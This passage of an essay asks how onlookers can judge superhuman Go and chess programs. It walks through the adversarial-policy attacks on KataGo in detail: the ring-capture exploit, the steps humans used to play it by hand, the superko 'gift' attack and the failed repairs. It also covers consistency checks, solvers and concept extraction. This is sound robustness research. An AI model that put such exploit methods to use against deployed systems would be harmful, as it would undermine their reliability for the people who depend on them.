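**(chance that the second agrees if the first is right) / (chance that the second agrees if the first is wrong)**

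Suppose a second program agrees with 95% of the first program's choices, whether they are good or bad. The ratio is 1, so its agreement is no evidence that a move is good. If it agrees with 95% of the good choices but only 50% of the bad ones, the ratio is 1.9, and its agreement nearly doubles the odds that the move is good. A copy of the same network is close to the first case, while KataGo's approval of move 37 is nearer to the second.

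The formula also applies to human commentators. Professionals study the same openings, learn the same sayings and often listen to each other during a broadcast, so if ten of them call a move a mistake, that may be little more evidence than one independent opinion.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. A program's rating instead summarizes its past results, so the spectator should not count the rating and the track record as separate evidence.

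Interests matter more for the people around the program than for the program itself. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A game program has no money at stake, but its developers may benefit if the public takes its odd moves for genius. Professionals have reputations to protect too. Goldman worries more about biases shared by a whole field, because a novice will not discover them by consulting more people in it.

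That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Checking whether an expert was right seems to require the expertise that the novice lacks, but Goldman answers that some claims a novice can't judge at one time are easy to check later. In 2000, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, even if the novice has no idea how the predictions work.

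Anyone can check the claim that AlphaGo will win by waiting for the game to end, but they can't check the claim that move 37 was a good move that way. A spectator can therefore confirm that a program wins far more often than people do and still be unable to directly check a move that an expert disputes. Chess endings with seven pieces or fewer are an exception, because the spectator can look up the move in a tablebase and settle the argument without understanding either side.

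## Errors that a superhuman Go program makes and an amateur can see

A *blind spot* is a type of position that a program consistently misjudges, however strong it is elsewhere. KataGo has one that human players can recognise, explain and exploit. Another program was the first player known to exploit this blind spot, about three years after KataGo became public.

### Training an opponent for one program

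Wang and colleagues set out to beat KataGo without building a better Go player. They trained an *adversarial policy*, a player that learns only to exploit one particular opponent. Their method changes ordinary self-play training in three ways:

- The adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo, which does not learn. It learns only from its own turns, because it is meant to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
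- On the adversary's turns, its search uses its own network. On KataGo's turns, the search draws a reply from KataGo's policy network. The adversary can therefore plan around mistakes that a sound opponent would never make.
- The adversary starts from a random network and faces early, weak versions of KataGo. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

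The researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they did not use the network's weights. On the board, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. Training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. After its last move in these games, KataGo predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted this was a real weakness, since the attack works only under computer scoring. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

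They repeated the training against this patched version. The second adversary used about 14% of KataGo's computing, and its wins do not depend on a scoring rule. With 600 visits per move, it had these results against the ordinary, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
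| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is based on fifty games, so it is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. But KataGo still lost most of those games with ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The adversary itself plays like a beginner. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary, no single scale of strength can rank them all consistently.

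### The ring

An expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a closed ring, which the researchers call a *cyclic group*.

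From move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from outside. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until the adversary played move 189, after which both the ring and the game were lost. According to the expert, someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a saving move.

KataGo's failure to defend was a real mistake, but its estimated chance of winning showed almost no sign of danger. In games like this, the estimate usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

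A beginner who noticed that the ring was running out of liberties would have been right to think it was in danger. A spectator who followed Yudkowsky's original rule would have wrongly assumed that the ring was safe for some reason too deep for people to see. Another, knowing that programs play slack moves when far ahead, might have mistaken KataGo's neglect of the ring for normal play.

### Why more search is not enough

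More search corrects some of these errors. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions when it searched with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000.

The adversary learned to compensate for KataGo's extra search by making the capture unavoidable further in advance. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits and gave it a billion visits on each, but it chose a losing move in all five.

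The search's rule for selecting moves may explain this. If the value network rates the ring as safe in every position before the capture, a move that defends it looks no better than any other. The search has to reach the capture itself many times before the moves' average values change.

### Humans play the attack

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. He then played it without help from a computer, in four steps:

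1. Build a small group and let the program surround it with a ring.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program defends.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. He gave the KGS program handicaps of three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues say that a professional with nine extra stones would have a virtually 100% chance of winning against any human or machine.

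Shin Jinseo lost one of his three games against KataGo even with two handicap stones. The programs and conditions differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. But Shin played ordinary Go, while Pelrine steered every game towards one kind of position.

The attack is difficult to carry out. *Go has been un-solved*, an essay about the discovery, puts Pelrine at roughly the level of an international master in chess and says readers probably could not carry out the attack themselves. Seeing that the ring needs defending takes much less skill than building it and winning the rest of the game.

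Some commenters on the essay objected that people had not really beaten KataGo, because a program found the weakness using a lot of computation. The essay's author replied that a chess player who learns a refutation from a computer and then plays it has still won the game. Human experts played with KataGo for years without predicting this weakness, but they could easily see the error once it was on the board. A program can therefore look efficient relative to human judges for years because nobody has shown them a position that exposes its error.

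Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, with no further training and a search that still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Those rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat these programs. People have since used the attack by hand against ELF OpenGo and the programs FineArt and Sai. A second program of the same general design may therefore rate the same bad move as good.

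### Counting the same liberties twice

In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, explained what he thinks goes wrong. KataGo's network was a *convolutional network*, in which each point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours at each layer. Information about a distant stone therefore travels one step per layer.

Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing messages along its stones. A stone might receive the message "three liberties to the east", add one of its own, and pass "four" to the west. This works if the group branches like a tree, because each liberty enters the count from one direction only. In a ring, the message can travel all the way round, so the network can count the same liberties again.

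In a simplified example with invented numbers, a ring of 16 stones has three liberties. A count that moves from stone to stone returns to its starting point after 16 steps. If nothing marks the liberties as already counted, the second lap raises the total to six and the third to nine. A group with nine liberties usually has plenty of time, so the network would rate the ring as safe even though its three liberties leave it in immediate danger of capture.

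A correct method would have to track the liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Training did little to reward such a method. Wu estimates that less than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that is not already safe for other reasons.

The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgment usually disappears if he breaks the ring, even when the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits, changing or moving one or two stones, and found that a few sets of values in one late layer of the network changed sharply when the ring was broken or completed. Later training on ring positions changed the same values. These results are good evidence that the ring causes the error, but they do not show that the network is counting in circles.

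The essay's author doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems where a group has internal liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo solves them when there is no ring but fails when there is one. He was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right.

### Weaknesses that programmers already knew

Before the ring was discovered, Go programmers knew of several other positions that their programs misplayed. Wang and colleagues list them, drawing largely on discussions with Wu.

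The *ladder* is one of the first tactics beginners learn. One player chases a chain of stones diagonally across the board, and each side has only one sensible move each turn. The chase ends at the edge of the board or when it runs into other stones, so a stone on the far side can decide the outcome. A person can follow the diagonal by eye, but programs sometimes misjudge ladders even with thousands of search visits. Wu gave KataGo separate code that reads ladders and passes the answer to the network.

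Programs have also failed to notice that a very large group was within a move or two of capture. KataGo now also receives liberty counts from ordinary code, but it still misjudges ring-shaped groups, presumably because the danger begins many moves before the liberties run out.

Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is an opening sequence with variations in which a player must find unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training. The researchers' project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the weakness seems to have reappeared in a program they trained without these variations.

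Wang and colleagues built another example by hand, a position in which Black wins by connecting two of its groups whenever White plays between them. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that KataGo fails because Black must keep doing this for a long time without a mistake.

According to Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues (2022) looked for errors by adding two specially chosen moves to a position. The moves hardly changed KataGo's evaluation at 800 visits, but they made KataGo play badly when it had fewer than 50 visits.

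Wang and colleagues criticise this design as unrealistic, because KataGo's network takes recent moves into account and the altered record implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. They also point out that an attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Both criticisms are fair if the aim is to win games. The experiment still shows that minor details can make a network misjudge a position, but only when the program searches very little. Wang and colleagues rate KataGo as superhuman at 128 visits, well above the range that Lan and colleagues exploited.

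### Three attempts to repair the ring weakness

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon won less than 6% of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits.

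*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair on later KataGo networks, along with two new repairs. The first new repair took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo.

For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a *transformer*, in which every point can draw directly on information from every other point. If convolution caused the trouble with rings, this program should have avoided it. They estimate that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

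New adversaries beat all three defences. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
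| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network did not necessarily get worse, because it faced a different adversary from the December one.

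The gift attack exploits Go's *superko* rule, which forbids a move that would repeat an earlier position, rather than a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. In a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, Wu wrote that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same whichever superko rule is in force. Similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games, so he suspects that the network has overgeneralised from them. The trick is only two or three moves deep, so more search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring attack.

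Wu also explained why training on some rings does not protect KataGo against others. A ring can be large or small, the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may or may not be racing an outside group for liberties. These features combine into a vast number of situations, and an adversary needs only one that training has not covered. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces plenty of them for KataGo to learn from.

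The transformer's defeat counts against part of Wu's explanation. A convolutional network may be especially prone to counting in circles, but the transformer, which lacks that limitation, also misjudged rings. Even the original adversary, trained against convolutional KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. The defeat doesn't count against the other part of his explanation, that self-play contains too few rings. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never have to correct a method that both sides share.

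The repairs helped each version in the nine-round series beat most of the earlier attacks, given a little search, and new attacks usually became less effective as the program searched more. Finding attacks in that series took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But an attacker needs only one that works, and the new adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computing that went into its opponent. According to the site *Adversarial policies in Go*, Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network by hand when it played without search, though the attack demands more precision when the network searches more.

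### KataGo since May 2024

KataGo has changed since these tests. Its training site announced a new version of the program in April 2025. More recently, AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has released transformer-based networks that misread fewer complicated fights. AI Sensei gives no figures for rings, and it sells analysis that uses these networks.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published test of the new networks against freshly trained adversaries, and nobody seems to know how much of the weakness remains. The failure of Tseng and colleagues' transformer shows that a transformer design alone does not fix it. But their program was much weaker than KataGo and learned only from self-play, without KataGo's extra ring positions, so its failure does not show that the new networks would fail too.

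### Does a weakness this rare matter?

One could reply that these errors shouldn't change how much people trust KataGo in ordinary games. Wu estimates that dangerous large rings occur in less than one game in 1,000, so even if KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Wu also says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

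The reply is right about most games. If KataGo plays an odd move in a quiet opening with no ring on the board, its weakness with rings is little reason to side with the commentator who dislikes the move.

But the estimate is for games in which nobody is trying to make a ring, and Pelrine could make one whenever he wanted. A program's win rate against opponents who play normally is therefore weak evidence of how it will do against opponents who have studied it.

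These errors also happen partly because the positions are rare. KataGo's network learned from its own games, so it had the least practice in positions that rarely or never came up in them. Its thousands of wins also came mostly from common positions, so they are good evidence of how well it plays in similar positions, but much weaker evidence for a position that almost never occurred.

Once an observer sees a ring on the board, the rarity of rings no longer matters. The base rate for the previous section's calculation is then how often KataGo goes wrong in positions of this type. Nobody has measured that rate for all rings. It is below 100%, since KataGo sometimes broke out of the adversary's trap, often with moves that it might have played anyway. But the rate was clearly far higher than KataGo's error rate in ordinary positions, at least before the extra training.

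The ring is easy to look for now that people know about it. The gift attack shows that the programs had other blind spots, and nobody knows how many remain. In several of the known cases, though not in the complicated Flying Dagger opening, a person can find the right answer by applying a simple rule exactly: following the ladder to the edge, counting each liberty once, connecting whenever the opponent tries to cut, or checking whether a capture repeats the position. The programs' networks learn patterns that usually give the right answer but can fail where they disagree with the exact rule.

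When an expert says that a move "feels slow", they are making a broad judgment about the whole board, and KataGo earned its record by making such judgments better than people do. But that record is a poor reason to dismiss an expert's claim that a group has three liberties and needs four to survive, because anyone can check that claim by counting.

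## How players test a suspicious move

Players can settle an argument about liberties by counting, but most objections to a program's moves are vaguer. KataGo's strange approach move in the first handicap game of July 2026 upset a month of Shin Jinseo's preparation, yet Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as estimating that it lost about one point. Players can't clearly expose a loss that small by playing out the position.

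Top players can use AI to help judge such moves. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo*, professionals and the Korean national team study with KataGo, and television commentators use it too. Seoul Shinmun's *AI로 AI 잡았다… 승률 99% 끝까지 지킨 ‘신공지능’* (2026) describes Shin as treating AI as a teacher. In an interview with Seoul Shinmun that August, he said he uses it to study his opponents, find his own weaknesses and see where humans in particular go wrong. He also said most leading players have memorised the *blue spots*, the moves a program rates best.

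Shin doesn't always play the moves that worked in practice. He had found a reply to KataGo's first move in game 3 that gave him a high win probability but always led to similar games. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that he thought for nearly two and a half minutes and played something else because he wanted to try a new path.

When professionals study this way, they judge human moves against the program's choice. To test one of the program's moves, they need evidence beyond the score that led the program to choose it. The checks below are in roughly the order a strong player would try them.

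### Look for a refutation

The player puts the most dangerous reply on the board, lets the program answer, and continues until the result is clear. If the program loses a group or gets checkmated, the player goes back and lets it try other defences, because a refutation has to work against all of them. If every attempted refutation fails and the player can see why, the move looks more likely to be sound.

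Entering the reply by hand matters because the program may never have searched it. If KataGo's policy network gives the reply a probability of one in 1,000, then with the constants used earlier, the search would not try it until about 33,000 visits to the position after the suspicious move. At 4,096 visits, already enough for superhuman play, KataGo would rate the move as good without searching the reply that refutes it. Once a human plays the reply, the search uses every further visit to examine the program's possible answers.

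A sound refutation proves the move bad, but failing to find one proves little, since the person looking may not be strong enough to find it. Shin doesn't expect to find many refutations. He told Korea JoongAng Daily that clever moves could lure the program into mistakes in the AlphaGo era, but that a player now has to rely on skill. The ring attack shows that, as late as 2024, this view was too pessimistic for at least one type of position.

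A player who finds a line that beats the program can also blame the wrong move. In the ring game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its stones until move 189, so their capture doesn't show that surrounding the small group more than 100 moves earlier was a mistake. The player has to work backwards from the loss to the last position in which the program could still have avoided it.

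### Search longer from the position after the move

If no refutation turns up, the player can give the program more time, preferably starting from the position after the move, because a search from the position before it spends part of its time on alternatives. As the search gets deeper, the evaluation should hold or improve if the move is good but obscure, and fall if it is an error.

Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, found this pattern in moves that people admire. They collected 8,574 games from popular studies on the chess site Lichess, in which users had marked 820 moves as brilliant with two exclamation marks. They compared these with moves that users had marked as good or given other annotations that weren't negative. They searched each position with two networks, Leela's and Maia, at five search sizes from 10 to 100,000 positions.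 Maia learned from human games to play like people, and the version they used had a modest rating of about 1900.

With only 10 positions searched, Leela's network tended to rate the brilliant moves below the others. With more search, it ended up giving them higher winning chances than the others. Maia at first rated the brilliant moves much less favorably than Leela did, and even with its largest search, its rating stayed well below Leela's.

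Zaidi and Guerzhoy also trained a classifier to predict which moves people had called brilliant. Using all the search-tree data, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler classifier that used only the winning chances from the largest searches was right 61% of the time. When the researchers changed only Maia's evaluation of a move, replacing it with a certain loss, the main classifier's brilliance score rose by only about 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. People seem to call a move brilliant when it is both strong and hard to see.

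A weak program's low evaluation of a suspicious move is poor evidence that the move is an error. The study doesn't show that a rising evaluation separates brilliant moves from blunders, because the researchers left out moves that users had marked as bad. The users may also have known who won the game, or consulted an engine, before they gave moves exclamation marks.

The classifier would be much less useful on ordinary games, where brilliant moves are rare. If one move in 100 were brilliant, its hit rate of 71% and false-alarm rate of 15% would mean that only about one in 22 of the moves it flagged was brilliant.

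Shin told Seoul Shinmun that 20 seconds per move is enough for KataGo to play the blue spot every time. That is reasonable to expect in ordinary positions, but it means only that KataGo would choose the same move after a longer search. If the network makes the same error throughout the search tree, a longer search repeats it, as KataGo's did with rings of stones.

### Follow the estimate over the next moves

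A program's estimate for a position assumes that it will play its best move, so playing that move should hardly change the estimate. A player can test a suspicious move by making it, reading the estimate again, and continuing with the program's preferred moves for both sides. If the estimate drops sharply, at least one of the readings was badly wrong. The program should choose the opponent's moves too, because a human opponent's blunder could raise the estimate even if the suspicious move was bad.

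Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) ran the first step of this check on Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They used 400,000 positions from a database of chess games, with 400 search steps per position. Leela's estimate changed by more than five percentage points in 2.6% of the positions and by more than 25 points in 0.03%, or about 120 positions.

In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate. A player could have caught this blunder by trying the move in the program first and checking the new estimate.

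Fluri and colleagues also tested positions with only one legal move. Playing a forced move can't change who is winning, so if the program's evaluation changes a lot after the move, it must have been wrong before or after. The evaluation changed by more than 25 points in about 0.01% of these positions.

A steady estimate is much weaker evidence that a move is sound than a collapsing one is that it was a mistake. AlphaGo's estimate stayed high after its error in game 4, and KataGo's usually stayed above 99% until about a move before its ring was captured. In another ring game, shown by Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate jumps up and down between moves 248 and 272 during a *ko* fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and must play elsewhere in between. Such swings are a sign that the program is misreading the position, but they don't show which estimate is right.

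A drop in the program's estimate also needs careful interpretation when a human played the move. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that at move 102 of his second game against KataGo, Shin cut White's large central group in two, although KataGo calculated a lower win probability for fighting. The cut worked, and Shin later told Seoul Shinmun that he had been seven or eight points ahead without knowing it and would have played more safely if he had known. The quiet move may have been better, as KataGo's estimate indicated, but Shin had to choose without seeing the program's estimate of the score.

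### Ask a program of a different design

A second program helps most when it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. If the two disagree about a position, the player can have them play it out several times, each taking the side it rates higher. If one program keeps losing from a position it rated as won, its evaluation was probably wrong.

In the ring games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high and then collapsed, while the adversary's estimates for the same games changed more slowly and were less extreme. Wang and colleagues had built the adversary on KataGo's network design, so its better judgment must have come from its training, which included many rings. The transformer trained on ordinary self-play had a different architecture but still misjudged rings. A second Go program with a new architecture and the usual training may therefore be less useful for checking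 a suspicious move than its design suggests.

Chess players can test a move with a wider variety of programs, because Stockfish and Leela differ in both search and network. But Fluri and colleagues found that Stockfish also violated all of their consistency checks, so players can't treat either program as the final authority on the other.

The same caution applies to commentators who have KataGo open. A professional who objects to a move before seeing KataGo's analysis provides more independent evidence than one who approves of it afterwards.

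### Compare the move with an exact solution

In chess endings with few pieces, players can check whether the move is a mistake in a tablebase, which records the result of every position under perfect play. Nothing similar exists for a whole game of Go, but programs can now solve many *life-and-death problems*, which are about whether a particular group of stones can avoid capture, and prove the answers correct.

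*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how such proofs work. If White is trying to live, the solver needs to find just one good reply to each possible black move. A line of play ends when White's stones are *unconditionally alive*, which means Black couldn't capture them even with an unlimited number of moves in a row.

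Checking every black move on a board of 361 points would take far too long. The solver therefore finds a *relevance zone*, the region that contains everything White's defence depends on. If Black plays outside it, White's plan still works, so the solver can treat all those moves as a pass. Earlier solvers relied on a person to mark the region, and they could give the wrong answer if it was too small.

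A neural network suggests which moves the solver should try first. Its mistakes can waste a lot of time, but they can't make a finished proof wrong. In one problem, the network ranked a roundabout move first, and one version of the solver spent about 300,000 search steps on it before proving that a different move worked.

The researchers used 106 problems from *Life and Death Dictionary*, a collection by the grandmaster Cho Chikun. An older method had solved 11 of them. The newest solver proved 83, each within five minutes on a single graphics card.

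For two problems, the solvers found answers that the book doesn't accept. In one, Cho gives a single correct first move, but a different move turned out to save the group too, so it would have been wrong to call that move a mistake because the group would die. In the other, Cho mentions the solver's move but counts it as a failure because Black keeps the group alive with less territory than it could have had. The solver's only goal was to keep the stones alive, so its answer differs from Cho's because of the goal, not the analysis.

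If a commentator says that a move is bad because it leaves a group dead, a solver may be able to prove whether the group is dead. That proof wouldn't show whether saving the group was worth a move when there was a larger gain elsewhere. Many questions are also still too hard for solvers. The solver failed on 23 of the 106 problems within its five-minute limit, and Shih and colleagues note that AlphaZero-like programs have not produced a definitive answer to a notoriously hard problem in the classic collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*.

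### Change something that should not matter

Even without an exact solution, a player can check whether the program's evaluations are consistent. Rotating a Go board by 90 degrees, or swapping the two sides in chess along with whose turn it is, doesn't change whether the player to move is winning. If the program's evaluation for that player changes, it must be wrong about at least one of the two positions.

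Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela, again with 400 search steps. They could swap the sides in any position, but they could rotate and reflect only positions without pawns or castling, since pawns move in one direction.

| Change to the position | Positions | Estimate moved more than 2.5 points | More than 5 points | More than 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or reflected | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.09% |
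| The two sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The two rows aren't directly comparable. The ordinary positions came from real games, while the pawnless ones were artificial and of a type rare in master games. For each pawnless position, the researchers also recorded the largest difference among several rotations and reflections. Still, the pattern resembles the one with rings in Go, where the program was least reliable in positions it had rarely encountered.

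When Leela searched 1,600 steps per position, an algorithm that kept altering positions to make it less consistent found up to nine times as many contradictions as random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search removed only two-thirds to 85% of the contradictions.

Stockfish's contradictions may be less serious. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study that had found many of them. That study let Stockfish look only five moves ahead for each side and included randomly generated positions. The results held up under those conditions, but Stockfish was far more consistent with positions from real games and deeper searches. The differences disappeared beyond a certain depth, which varied by position.

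Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines the legal moves. A shallow search skips some lines, and the order determines which ones. They regard this as a normal feature of the search, not a bug. Chess practitioners they consulted said that people now search deeper than the original study did, because computers and engines have improved.

A search that hasn't gone deep enough may mislead a player. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns, a slight advantage. With the sides swapped, it put the same player ahead by 2.17 pawns, a decisive one. Both searches went 20 half-moves deep. The two figures should have been equal, so at least one was wrong by three-quarters of a pawn or more. The player should search both versions more deeply before trusting either.

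A program that gives the same answer when the board is rotated or reflected may still be wrong. KataGo by default averages its policy network's output over rotated and reflected boards, so this check is less likely to expose an inconsistency. Even without the averaging, rotating the board leaves a ring of stones intact, so a network that misjudges rings can give the same wrong answer every time. Breaking the ring by moving a stone or two is a better test, because it removes the suspected cause of the error. But the player has to suspect the ring first and make sure the edit doesn't change the correct answer.

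Language models do poorly on the same test, which is a reason not to ask a chatbot for the second opinion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave six language models 500 chess positions without pawns, along with the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. The models often labeled the rotated position illegal.

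### A corner sacrifice put through the checks

Shih and colleagues analyse a problem from the second volume of Cho's dictionary in which White must move first and save a group. The problem also appears in *Xuanxuan Qijing*, a classic Chinese collection. The solution starts with a move that the researchers call beyond intuition, and requires White to sacrifice three stones in the corner. Although the move comes from a problem book rather than a program's game, it is a good example because the solver's network badly misjudged it.

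The policy network ranked the move second, with a probability of 0.11, so the search would have tried it early. The value network's evaluation after the move was 0.99 for Black, equivalent to a 99.5% chance that White's group would die, so anyone who looked only at that number would have called the move a blunder.

The obvious way for Black to refute the move is to capture, but this fails. In the main line, Black takes four white stones, and White then plays on the points the capture opened up. This gives White two ways to live, and Black can block only one.

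A longer search moved the average evaluation for Black from 0.99 to −0.95, or a 2.5% chance of killing the group. No more than about one in 40 of the later evaluations could have been as wrong as the first, even if all the others were −1.

In a similar problem in the same study, the network still gave Black only about a 20% chance of winning one move later, in a position that Black wins. Watching the estimate for a move or two would therefore have been a poor test of this type of sacrifice.

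Players can test a suspicious move by getting a second opinion. Two versions of the solver agree that White lives, one after 251,137 search steps and the other, which reuses local patterns, after 22,992. They share a network, so agreement between their early estimates would mean little. Cho's 1987 book is more independent and gives the same first move.

**Exact solution.** Both versions completed a proof, which doesn't rely on the network's evaluations. The proof also serves as the last check, because it holds for every position with the same stones inside the relevance zone. If White follows the solution, no change to the rest of the board can kill the group.

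The move is therefore good for its stated purpose, and the network's 99.5% was an error. The move's value in a game is still uncertain, because the solver stops when the stones are safe and doesn't count how much territory they surround or what Black gains on the outside. If a larger move is available elsewhere, White might do better to play it and let the group die. A player would have to go back to a program's estimate for the whole board to judge that.

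## Whether people can come to understand the good strange moves

A solver can prove that a strange move works without giving players anything they can use in their next game. A good move can also pass all the other tests of a suspicious move and still be hard to understand. Two people who agree that such a move is good may still disagree about whether it is beyond human understanding or nobody has explained it yet.

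A player who understands the idea behind a program's move can apply it in positions they have never seen, rather than only repeating the move in the position where they saw it.

Chess masters have put some machine ideas into words by studying games. For example, Press and Golubev mention that masters found AlphaZero often advances its rook's pawn to h6 when the opponent has castled kingside, which restricts the enemy king. But people who look for patterns in games may mainly notice patterns that fit concepts they already have.

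### Finding an idea inside AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network and then tried to teach them to grandmasters. (The journal PNAS published a later version in 2025.)

Each layer of the network turns a position into a long list of numbers called *activations*. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction among these activations, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. The weighted sum of the activations then measures how strongly the concept is present.

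They find the weights as follows:

1. Pick positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves.
2. From each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers and several lines that it examined and rejected.
3. Find the simplest weights that separate the preferred line from the rejected ones.

If v is the list of weights, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, the third step is to make the sum of the absolute values of v as small as possible, subject to

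**v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ for every t**

In a toy example, a layer has three activations, (3, 1, 6) in the preferred line and (3, 2, 1) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 0, 1) give 6 and 1, so they separate the lines using only the third number. Keeping the sum small pushes most weights to zero. All-zero weights would also meet the condition as written, so in practice the calculation must require a positive gap. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

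The researchers first tried the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the weights gave the right order for 99% of new examples when the concept was a type of piece, and for 92% when it was a strategic theme. Pushing the activations in the direction of a strategic theme also helped AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme, which suggests the network uses these directions to choose moves. New concepts can't be checked against labels, because nobody has labelled examples of them.

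Schut and colleagues then applied two filters.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

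To test whether each concept was novel, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, then found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its weights more accurately than those from human games, however many directions they used. This test removed another 27.1%.

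About 17 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would survive both filters. People may be able to understand some of the rest too, since many candidates were already known or applied to only one position. But the survivors are a favourable sample, because the researchers chose concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network.

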